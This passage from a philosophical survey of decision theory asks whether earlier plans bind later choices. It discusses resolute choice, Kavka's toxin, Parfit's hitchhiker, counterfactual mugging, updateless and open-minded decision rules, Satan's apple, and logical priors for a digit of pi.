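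If the evidence instead permits both probabilities, the couple can reasonably disagree even if they know the same things. The bettor's move from 0.6 to 0.8 may still seem arbitrary, and people who change their minds arbitrarily have trouble carrying out projects, so she has a good reason to want stable opinions and to pay for them. But the loss itself can't show that she is required to have them, because the couple suffers the same kind of loss without breaking any requirement.

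### Resolute choice and the toxin

McClennen and Gauthier defend the authority of plans without relying on arguments about bookmakers. In a 1990 book, McClennen distinguished three ways of dealing with a plan that a person will later want to abandon. A myopic chooser adopts the best plan without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser, like Strotz's consumer, predicts her later choices and picks the best plan she will actually follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she has adopted it.

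For the bettor with Ellsberg's urn, myopic choice was worth $10/3 by her initial standards, sophisticated choice $5 and resolute choice $20/3.

Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test, because the later self gains nothing by complying. The chooser gets $1 million if she intends to drink a toxin that would make her ill for a day. If the illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it is worth $999,000. A sophisticated chooser can't form the intention, so she gets nothing, and she would pay up to $999,000 for a device that would make her drink. A resolute chooser can form the intention because she expects to act on it.

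This is a strong argument for wanting to be resolute but a weaker one for drinking, since by the afternoon the money is in the bank and drinking will not add to it. McClennen answers that a resolute agent's preferences in the afternoon take account of the plan she adopted. If that means she has come to prefer drinking, she has an ordinary reason to drink, like the hitchhiker who hates to break her word. If she still prefers not to drink, McClennen has to explain why she should act against that preference, and he can't appeal to the $999,000, because she keeps the million dollars either way.

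Gauthier offered a more selective view in 1994. He argued that an agent should continue with a plan if she can expect to do better by continuing than she would have done had she never adopted it. The toxin drinker passes this test because she will be ill but a millionaire. Someone whose threat did not deter an attack fails the test if carrying out the threat would harm her, because she would have done better never to have made it.

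By this test, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver, since without a plan to pay she would probably still be in the desert. But someone who hears that Omega's coin landed tails should refuse, because paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never planned to pay. Gauthier's test therefore gives a plan authority only over a later self who has already benefited from it. This limit is a natural one, and it may explain why many people would pay the driver but not Omega. However, under the test the hitchhiker must compare paying with never having had the plan, which is no longer an option. In the city she can only pay or not pay, and not paying leaves her $1,000 richer.

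Michael Bratman's theory of intention, which he set out in a 1987 book, gives plans a more modest kind of authority. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate what they do today with what they will do next week. Intentions help with this only if people don't keep reopening them. Bratman therefore thinks it is rational to have habits of leaving intentions alone unless something comes up that the plan didn't allow for. The concert organiser who hears a bad forecast can book the hall, as she planned, without redoing her calculations.

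This supports keeping to a plan when reconsidering would take effort or lead to confusion. It gives little support for drinking the toxin, because it takes no effort to see that drinking will only make you ill. Bratman does not think you should drink it. In later work he proposed asking how you would feel about your choice once the plan was over. Someone who gives in to a third glass of wine will probably regret it in the morning, so she has a reason to keep to her limit even while she would prefer to drink. There is no such reason to drink the toxin, because you will not regret leaving it in the glass.

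*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends another limited requirement, that rational agents should fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone who has decided to go to Paris, for example, should go on to decide how to get there. Even if this is right, the requirement seems to apply only to people who still have the plan, and it does not forbid them to drop it.

### Does an intention bind?

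Hedden rejects all requirements of this sort. According to his theory, time-slice rationality, your past and future attitudes have no direct bearing on which attitudes you ought to have now, and your beliefs about them should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments concerns a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates two exact duplicates of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as either duplicate. He thinks we can know what the duplicate in Los Angeles ought to believe without settling that question, because what she ought to believe depends only on her evidence. But conditionalization would constrain her by the original woman's probabilities only if she and the original woman are the same person.

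In another case, which Hedden takes from Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memories of the trip with false memories of the mountains as she arrives. Suppose she comes by the mountains and, on the road, is certain of this. Once inside, she should give it probability 1/2, because she would have the same memories either way. Conditionalization would require her to stay certain, since she has learned nothing new that bears on her route. Once inside, she would be willing to sell, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if she came by the mountains. On the road, she would pay up to 50 cents to prevent that sale, yet she would not be irrational at either time.

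These examples fit beliefs better than plans. The traveller has lost evidence, so nobody should expect a consistency axiom to apply to her. A person normally has to keep a promise only if she made it, so a plan's authority could depend on identity too. Hedden's article on time slices covers only what people ought to believe.

DiGiovanni extends the idea to plans by treating "you" before some news and "you" after it as two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. Neither has a privileged viewpoint that both must accept. The earlier self matters to the later one only as another agent it might need to coordinate with. If the earlier self can bind the later one, even by purely psychological means, it should do so when that is worthwhile. But merely forming an intention does not bind the later self. DiGiovanni compares forming an intention to declaring support for a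 social norm, which doesn't rationally oblige others to follow the norm.

One objection, which resembles Wallace's defence of his axiom, is that all actions take time, so we could never finish anything if our intentions had no authority over us. DiGiovanni replies that usually either nothing relevant changes between the intention and the act, or the intention itself causes the act and there is nothing left to decide. Neither is true of someone who planned to leave the $1,000 in one transparent box and now sees a million dollars in the other.

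Another objection is that people often get their future selves to do unpleasant things. DiGiovanni agrees that they do, but he thinks these cases involve ordinary motives. Someone who has made the effort to get to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret would feel bad about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up to take one transparent box and then feeling worse about taking both.

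He also worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* invites its readers to adopt a "generalized precommitment" together, on a count of three. They have bound themselves if counting to three changes what they will do. Otherwise, a good predictor will not be fooled, and a reader who later pays out of loyalty to the commitment may be paying for a benefit it never secured. Binding oneself is more drastic than forming an intention because, as Schwarz describes it, someone who commits herself to taking one box turns her future self into an automaton.

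### Why not skip the bomb?

Carlsmith (2021) raises a good question for anyone who wants to bind herself but denies that she should comply without being bound. In the desert, Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly set up an expensive device to make herself pay, such as a bomb that will blow off her arm in the city if she doesn't. Carlsmith asks why she should not "skip all this expensive faff with the bomb" and just pay. The question, which DiGiovanni quotes, comes from *Can you control the past?*, where Carlsmith argues that people can in a sense control events with which they have no causal contact. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical computer programs that receive the same inputs.

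The question is hard to dismiss because the bomb seems wasteful. If it costs $5,000, a hitchhiker who would pay the driver without it is just as likely to be rescued and saves the $5,000. Both hitchhikers still pay the driver $1,000.

DiGiovanni answers with another story. Suppose your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, comes across you and the driver in the city. The driver is frail and harmless, and demands that she burn $5. DiGiovanni thinks asking why the hitchhiker doesn't just pay is like asking why your mother doesn't just burn the money. She wants you to be alive, but you already are, and burning the money would not make you any safer.

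A defender of plans could reply that the story leaves out the driver's prediction. If he rescued you only because he foresaw that your mother would burn $5, it is less obvious that she should refuse. But adding the prediction doesn't give her a new reason that a believer in time slices would have to accept. It only makes her situation the same as the hitchhiker's, which the two sides already disagree about.

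The hitchhiker cannot choose between paying with a bomb and paying without one, either in the desert or in the city. In the desert, she would prefer to do without the bomb, but she can do so safely only if she will pay anyway, and she can't make that true just by wishing. In the city, if there is no bomb, the only expense she can still avoid is the $1,000. She would save $5,000 by being a person who complies with her plans, but that does not give her a reason to comply once she has been rescued.

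DiGiovanni grants that it might be reasonable for the earlier self to convince itself that plans have authority. Someone who succeeded would follow their plans without having to bind themselves in advance. But a belief can be useful without being true, so this doesn't show that plans have authority.

### Eve and the apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue that a rational agent can do badly just because she is unable to bind herself, so doing badly is not a sign of irrationality. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a fixed period. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

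In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10. Suppose her choice about one piece doesn't affect her choices about the others. Then taking the first piece gets her 1/2 more than refusing it, whatever else she does. If she takes only finitely many others, she stays in the Garden and has more apple. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, but with the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0.

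Eve's tastes stay the same, she forgets nothing and she gets no surprising news. If she could bind herself to take only the first n pieces, she would end up with 1 − 1/2ⁿ. No n is best, so she has no best plan that a consistency axiom could require her to follow. But she would give up any amount less than 10 for the power to bind herself, because for any such amount, some n would make it worthwhile.

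Planning to stop does not help her. If she plans to stop after a million pieces, she will still do better by taking one more when she gets there. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in these circumstances she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and caring only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Together the advisers get her expelled, although none has given bad advice. An evidential decision theorist might say that adviser 37 should refuse the piece if he thinks the others reason as he does, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this.

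Foresight is sometimes enough to avoid a bad outcome in infinite cases. In another of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. After each day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He always accepts and never reaches Heaven. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later ones he will accept. Eve doesn't make this mistake, because taking each piece is better whatever she chooses later.

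Arntzenius and colleagues do find a use for intentions. Suppose Fred wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often in an endless series of turns. No single turn makes a difference, so he is always indifferent between the two and says "0" every time. If he could have made success more likely by intending at the start to say "1", he was irrational not to form that intention. But if he formed it and still said "0" every time, they think none of his choices was irrational. On their view, an intention is valuable for what it causes, and Fred has no duty to follow it.

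Eve would need a very strong intention. As Jamie Dreier has pointed out, if she had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. The hitchhiker, by contrast, would benefit greatly from an intention that made her 99% likely to pay.

This sort of trouble also arises in finite cases. Meacham describes a man who is an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo. Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable predictor expected him to choose. Night falls in five hours, and if the man is still outside then, jackals will eat him, which would be worse. He is also tired and thirsty. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so according to causal decision theory he should turn round. He wanders back and forth for four hours before he has to choose. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight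 to either city and spend the four hours in a tavern.

Meacham denies that being unable to bind oneself excuses a decision theory's bad results, and adds that the excuse would help some theories more than others. Binding herself prevents an evidential decision theorist's loss in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but it can't help a causal decision theorist even in the original version if the predictor made the prediction before she was born. So if we excuse only the losses of people who can't bind themselves, the argument that evidential decision theorists end up richer becomes stronger. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who favour causal decision theory.

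The apple also creates a problem for the betting argument. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that a trader could exploit agents in Eve's position even though their preferences have no obvious defect. It concludes that if binding and other proposed solutions fail, we can't prove that preferences are irrational by showing that a trader could exploit them.

### Can a sequence of choices be irrational?

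The bomb and apple cases show only that it can be worthwhile to bind your later self. The bets against people who don't conditionalize show no more than this, unless rationality governs whole sequences of acts as well as single acts. If a good reason to adopt a plan were also a reason to carry it out, the case for resolute choice would show that the later self is required to follow the plan.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reconstructs the argument about sequences. Suppose someone ought to accept each of two deals, given her attitudes at the time, but ought not to accept both. Whatever she does, she will do something she ought not to do. No rational person could be in that position, so her attitudes must be irrational.

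Hedden replies that people can't choose sequences. If a hiker can wade across a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can, it would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden infers that an option must be something the agent believes is completely under her control, and he argues that only the decisions she can make now qualify. The bettor can decide today not to buy the bet back tomorrow. If she knows that this decision would last and fails to make it, she is irrational today. But if she makes it, wrongly believing that it will last, and then changes her mind, each of her decisions may have been rational when she made it.

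This is a good reply to the argument about sequences, but it does not refute resolute choice. A resolute chooser can agree that her only options are the decisions she can make now, and still claim that having adopted a plan yesterday gives her a reason to decide today to follow it. To reject that claim, Hedden needs his separate principle that what she ought to do now doesn't directly depend on her earlier attitudes, which McClennen and Gauthier deny.

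Suppose, contrary to Hedden, that a rule forbids accepting both deals. At first the bettor could satisfy it by declining either one, but once she had accepted the early deal, she could satisfy it only by declining the late one. The rule would then in effect give her plan authority. A rule against taking infinitely many pieces of apple would not guide Eve in the same way. It would forbid the whole sequence, but she could stop at any point and still satisfy it, so it would never require her to refuse the next piece.

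## Whose plan counts when it left something out, or nobody made it?

If a later self has to keep to an earlier plan, she needs to know which one, because an agent has had many earlier selves who knew different things. Most examples don't raise this question because they mention only one earlier moment.

### Which earlier self?

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies a causal decision theorist on Wednesday and fills the boxes that night, and she chooses on Friday. On Tuesday, her best plan is to take one box, because she can still influence the prediction. By Thursday, her best plan is to take both, only because Wednesday has passed. Telling her to follow her earlier plan doesn't help unless we also tell her which day's plan to follow.

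Cooper and colleagues mention a case where the predictor read her genes at birth. In that case, she would plan on any day of her life to take both boxes. So two agents could face the same boxes and equally accurate predictors, yet only one would ever have had a reason to plan on taking one box. It is hard to believe that this difference should matter on Friday, when neither can affect the prediction.

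An evidential decision theorist would plan to take one box on any of these days. But if she learns things gradually, her plans also depend on when she makes them. Suppose Omega, the honest predictor from the counterfactual mugging, tosses its coin on Monday night. On Tuesday a friend who saw the coin, and is right 995 times in 1,000, tells you it landed tails. On Wednesday Omega confirms this and asks for $100. As before, if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if you were someone who would pay after tails.

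| Day | Probability of heads | Value of paying if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the toss | 0.5 | +$4,950 |
| Tuesday, after the friend's report | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| Wednesday, after Omega's announcement | 0 | −$100 |

Monday's plan is to pay and Tuesday's is to refuse. Tuesday's self knows more, which seems a good reason to prefer its plan. Wednesday's self knows more still, so by the same reasoning the later self should always do what it thinks best. Someone who thinks you should pay has to explain why a self who knows less would plan better. Even then, it is unclear why we should stop at Monday instead of going back to the beginning of your life.

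### Going back to the beginning

Cohesive decision theory values strategies by the agent's initial credences, or probabilities. Meacham considers three accounts of these credences. They could be the first credences she actually had, but he finds it arbitrary to use her first ones instead of, say, her last. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that they are the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

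The last two accounts avoid giving authority to an infant's opinions, but the planner is no longer one of the agent's earlier selves, because everyone has always had some evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether only one set of credences is permissible for someone without evidence. If several sets are permissible, two people who know the same things about Omega could be required to act differently because of starting credences that neither remembers.

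Meacham also describes a version for agents who aren't sure what their initial credences were. The agent calculates a strategy's value under each set of credences she might have started with, then averages these values, weighting each by how probable she now thinks that set is. Suppose she initially gave heads a probability of either 0.5 or 0.001. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 if she started with 0.5 and −$89.90 if she started with 0.001, so she should pay if her probability for having started with 0.5 is above about 1.8%. This version makes the theory easier to apply, but the plan she must follow then depends partly on her present opinion about her past credences.

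Very early credences cause another problem. To learn what the world is like, an agent has to start by taking many strange possibilities seriously. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski imagines an agent who initially thinks she might end up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on her current information. Suppose her initial probability for Lizard World is 1/1,000, and the lizards would give her $10 million for being disposed to refuse Omega on Earth. By her initial credences, refusing is worth $10,000 and paying about $4,945. So even an updateless agent should refuse, although she can see that she is on Earth. Knowing that the lizards aren't there doesn't allow her to ignore them, since she also knows that the coin didn't land heads and still has to count that possibility.

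Demski also imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. An agent who plans from her initial credences judges each payment as good a policy as the first, so after two years she has paid $10,400 and will go on paying. He considers a rule that has her plan from credences that lag behind her evidence but eventually take in all of it, so that she pays for a while and then stops. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule, and the rule leaves open how long the lag should be. Her earliest self would also pay to prevent her credences from ever catching up with her evidence. Demski replies that we aren't sure which prior we should plan from, so we should be able to learn that we started with a bad one.

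His later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), treats the candidates for the right prior as parties to a bargain. The fallback is for the agent to act on her updated beliefs. She departs from it only if every candidate gains by its own standards, and she then picks the policy that maximizes the product of these gains. This prevents any one prior from overriding all the others, but the result depends on how we choose the parties. If "heads" and "tails" are the parties, paying Omega costs "tails" $100, so there is no bargain and she refuses. If all the parties are priors on which the coin is fair, each gains $4,950 and she pays. If one party is certain of Lizard World, it loses $10 million when she pays, so it can block the bargain. Demski acknowledges that, in general, two parties with exactly opposed interests can prevent any improvement on the fallback.

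### Possibilities nobody thought of

Demski's agent had Lizard World in mind from the start, but a planner can fail to think of a possibility. Her conditional decision then either has no entry for the relevant news, or has one she chose without understanding what the news might mean.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. He swerves if she would dare whatever he did, and dares if she would swerve on seeing him dare. Alice therefore plans always to dare. It hasn't occurred to her that he might be crazy and dare no matter what she would do.

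| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy one |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −1 | −1 |

Alice then sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy. If she is "closed-minded", she keeps to her plan and dares. If she is "open-minded", she asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy drivers beforehand, and follows the best policy under that prior. Always daring is worth −10 times the probability that he is crazy, and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if that probability is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal probability, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

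Open-minded updatelessness corrects a plan for possibilities the planner overlooked, but the later self must still make the sacrifices the corrected plan demands, whatever she has just seen. Suppose she decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of only 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so she keeps to it. But an ordinary predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the driver in front of her must be crazy, and she is about to crash.

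An open-minded Alice can also be exploited. If an ordinary predictor knows that seeing him dare will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will dare, and she will get −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best plan by her revised prior and avoid being exploited in this way. They prefer following the plan, which seems right if Alice trusts the revised prior, because otherwise she risks crashing into a crazy driver, a possibility she now takes seriously.

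The amount someone would give up to bind herself is less informative in such cases. Before the game, if Alice expected to swerve, she would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to bind herself to dare. Once she has thought of crazy drivers and given them a probability of 1/2, she thinks binding herself would have left her 4 units worse off. Her tastes haven't changed, and she arrived at the earlier figure only because she hadn't thought of crazy drivers.

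It is also hard to say what prior she should have had. A popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, requires someone who thinks of a new possibility to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If the organiser gave fine weather 0.6 and rain 0.4, and then gives snow 0.1, she should lower the others to 0.54 and 0.36. But the principle doesn't determine how probable the new possibility is, which Alice needs to know. Macé and colleagues also report an objection, made by Anna Mahtani and by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

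Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, describe precisely how much of a strategy a player can choose in advance. An ordinary game has a single tree showing every move each player could make. A game with unawareness has a family of trees, some with branches missing. Whenever a player moves, one of these trees represents the game as she understands it at that point. Her awareness may grow as she plays, but it never shrinks. She can't anticipate discovering moves she hasn't yet imagined, so at the start she can choose only a partial strategy.

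Foo and Schipper prove that if a player who may be unaware of some moves has perfect recall, she can produce by randomising at each choice any odds she could produce by randomising among whole strategies at the start. The absent-minded driver lacked perfect recall, and for him the two methods gave different results. In ordinary games this equivalence also guarantees perfect recall, but it doesn't when players can be unaware of moves. So for the part of the game she can describe, a player with perfect recall loses nothing by leaving her randomising until later. For the rest, she had no earlier ranking of her options for dynamic consistency to preserve.

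### The value of leaving things open

Economists have a theory of why someone might prefer not to settle a choice in advance. Riella (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Dynamic Consistency*, gives the example of Jane, who chooses a bar in the morning and a drink in the evening. Following the economist David Kreps, he assumes that she never prefers a shorter drinks menu to a longer one that includes it. She is uncertain what she will feel like, so she values a menu A at

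V(A) = Σ π(s) × max U(x, s),

where π(s) is the probability of being in state s that evening, and the maximum is over the drinks x on the menu.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that Jane's friends will make her the designated driver, in which case she will want orange juice and alcohol will be worth nothing to her. Otherwise she is equally likely to want beer or wine. The drink she wants is worth 10. If she isn't driving, the other alcoholic drink is worth 6 and juice is worth nothing. A bar with beer and wine is worth 8 to her, a bar with beer and juice 8.4, and a bar with all three 10. If she had to order in the morning, her best choice would be worth 6.4.

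At lunch Jane learns that she won't be driving. The bar with beer and wine is now worth 10 to her and the one with beer and juice 8, so she now prefers the bar with wine, reversing her earlier preference. Riella looks for a way to test whether such a change is dynamically consistent when an observer can't see the states she has in mind. He requires that the bar she used to favour offered some flexibility that she no longer values. Jane's change meets this condition, because adding juice to the beer and wine was worth 2 in the morning and is worth nothing after lunch.

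This example is an argument against choosing a drink in advance, but not against choosing a rule. Jane would lose nothing by committing to order juice if she is driving and otherwise whichever of beer and wine she wants. But she can make such a rule only because she can list the states. *Introspective unawareness and observable choice* (2017), which cites Riella's paper, points out that theories of this kind often assume that people have acceptable plans they can put into words, and argues that a theory of learning under unawareness can't rely on this assumption. If Jane suspects that something she can't describe might change what she wants, no rule she can write down is as good as having the whole menu.

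How much this matters depends on what binding would gain. The sensible concert organiser from the original example gains nothing by binding herself to her plan, so she should leave herself free if there is even a tiny chance that an unforeseen event, such as a flood on the road to the park, will make the plan a bad one. Parfit's hitchhiker gains $979,010 by binding herself. If there were a 1% chance of something unforeseen, she should still bind herself unless she would expect to lose more than about $97 million by being bound in that event.

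Either of them might try adding an exception for anything she didn't foresee. But her later self would have to decide what counts as unforeseen, and may be tempted to count too much. If the driver in the desert expects the hitchhiker to find an excuse once she reaches the city, he will leave her behind, just as the ordinary predictor takes advantage of Alice.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

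There are some facts that no earlier self could have had a good reason not to know. Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega tells you that the digit is even (it is 8) and asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid if it was even.

Before you work out the digit, you might reasonably give odd and even a probability of 1/2 each. Paying if the digit is even then seems to be worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that this commits you to paying even after you have done the calculation. Suppose you have to write a program to face Omega for you, and the program will be able to calculate the digit easily. Deciding whether it pays when asked is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses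 $100 if it is even, so you write a program that pays. It should pay even if it can calculate the digit as easily as 2 + 2.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes a way to design such a program. The program inherits from its author a "logical prior" that gives some weight to an arithmetic in which the digit is odd. That arithmetic is inconsistent, but the author couldn't tell. The program looks for the procedure that does best on average across the theories of arithmetic in its prior. For an ordinary bet on the digit, the best procedure is to calculate it and bet accordingly, but for Omega's offer it is to pay.

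This gives the author a good reason to want a program that pays, but only because the author doesn't know the digit. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that no consistent assignment of probabilities can make the axioms of arithmetic certain and still give the digit an even chance of being odd. An ideal reasoner would therefore have been certain from the start that the digit was even, and would have planned to refuse. If the initial credences that matter are those of an ideal subject who knows all of mathematics, as they could be on Whitcomb's suggestion, there is no case for paying. The case requires a planner with limits like ours, and we have to decide which limits. You probably know that the second decimal digit of pi is 4, but as a small child you didn't and could have made a similar bet on it, and hardly anyone would want that earlier ignorance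 to settle a decision today.

The offer itself also has a problem. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have had to predict what you would do after verifying that it was even, but a correct calculation would have shown that it was odd. Another commenter suggests that Omega could go by whichever answer has the shorter proof, but someone else asks why you should lose the money just because the digit is easy to calculate. The offer makes sense if Omega instead predicts what you would do if you were merely told that the digit is even. But then you can't be sure that what Omega tells you is true, so you may have an ordinary reason to pay.

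Omega could also have chosen the digit because it was even. An agent who always pays in such cases would lose $100 to anyone who had looked up a few digits of pi. In a version from the same discussion, Omega avoids this by tossing a coin to decide whether odd or even digits will cost the agent money. Before the toss, even an agent who knew every digit of pi would be uncertain whether she would have to pay, and she would calculate the expected value of paying as $4,950. But this restores the original problem, because the coin could have landed the other way.

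### Planners who never existed

In Nesov's story you first hear of Omega's offer after the toss, so you never made a plan. If plans have authority because people adopt them, as resolute choice holds, you have no plan to keep. Someone who thinks you should pay anyway has to rely on the plan you would have made. This has some appeal, because it would be odd if whether you had to pay depended on whether Omega had happened to mention the offer a day earlier.

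For a newly created copy, we have to imagine both the planner and the plan. Armstrong's principle of irrelevant outside details requires her to act like a copy whose original went to sleep beforehand. Meacham sketches a more general approach, in which a single strategy assigns acts to every possible agent, and we judge that strategy using the credences anyone should have without evidence. He uses these credences partly to avoid having to choose a particular agent's. A copy would then do her part in the best strategy for everyone, whether or not she had a past.

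DiGiovanni objects that in such cases there was never an earlier self who could have wanted to bind the later one. He denies that a version of himself "floated around in a void" before knowing whether he would exist. Suppose a predictor creates a woman only because it foresees that she will give it $1,000. A planner who wanted her to exist, but was unsure whether she would, would have wanted her to pay. But the woman has always known that she exists, and nobody with her interests was ever in doubt about it.

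A defender can reply that the imaginary planner is only a device for working out which strategy is best and doesn't need to have existed. That is a fair answer, but we still have to decide what the planner wants. For example, a planner who adds up the gains of Armstrong's created copies would have them pay more for the coupon than one who averages the gains. If the copies had an original who cared about them, her preferences would determine which planner to use. Without an original, we have to choose the planner's preferences ourselves.

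The argument from consistency also no longer applies under this reply, since a woman with no past has no earlier self to disagree with. If she should pay the $1,000, it must be because it is right to judge acts by probabilities that leave out what she knows, and the consistency axiom can't show that.
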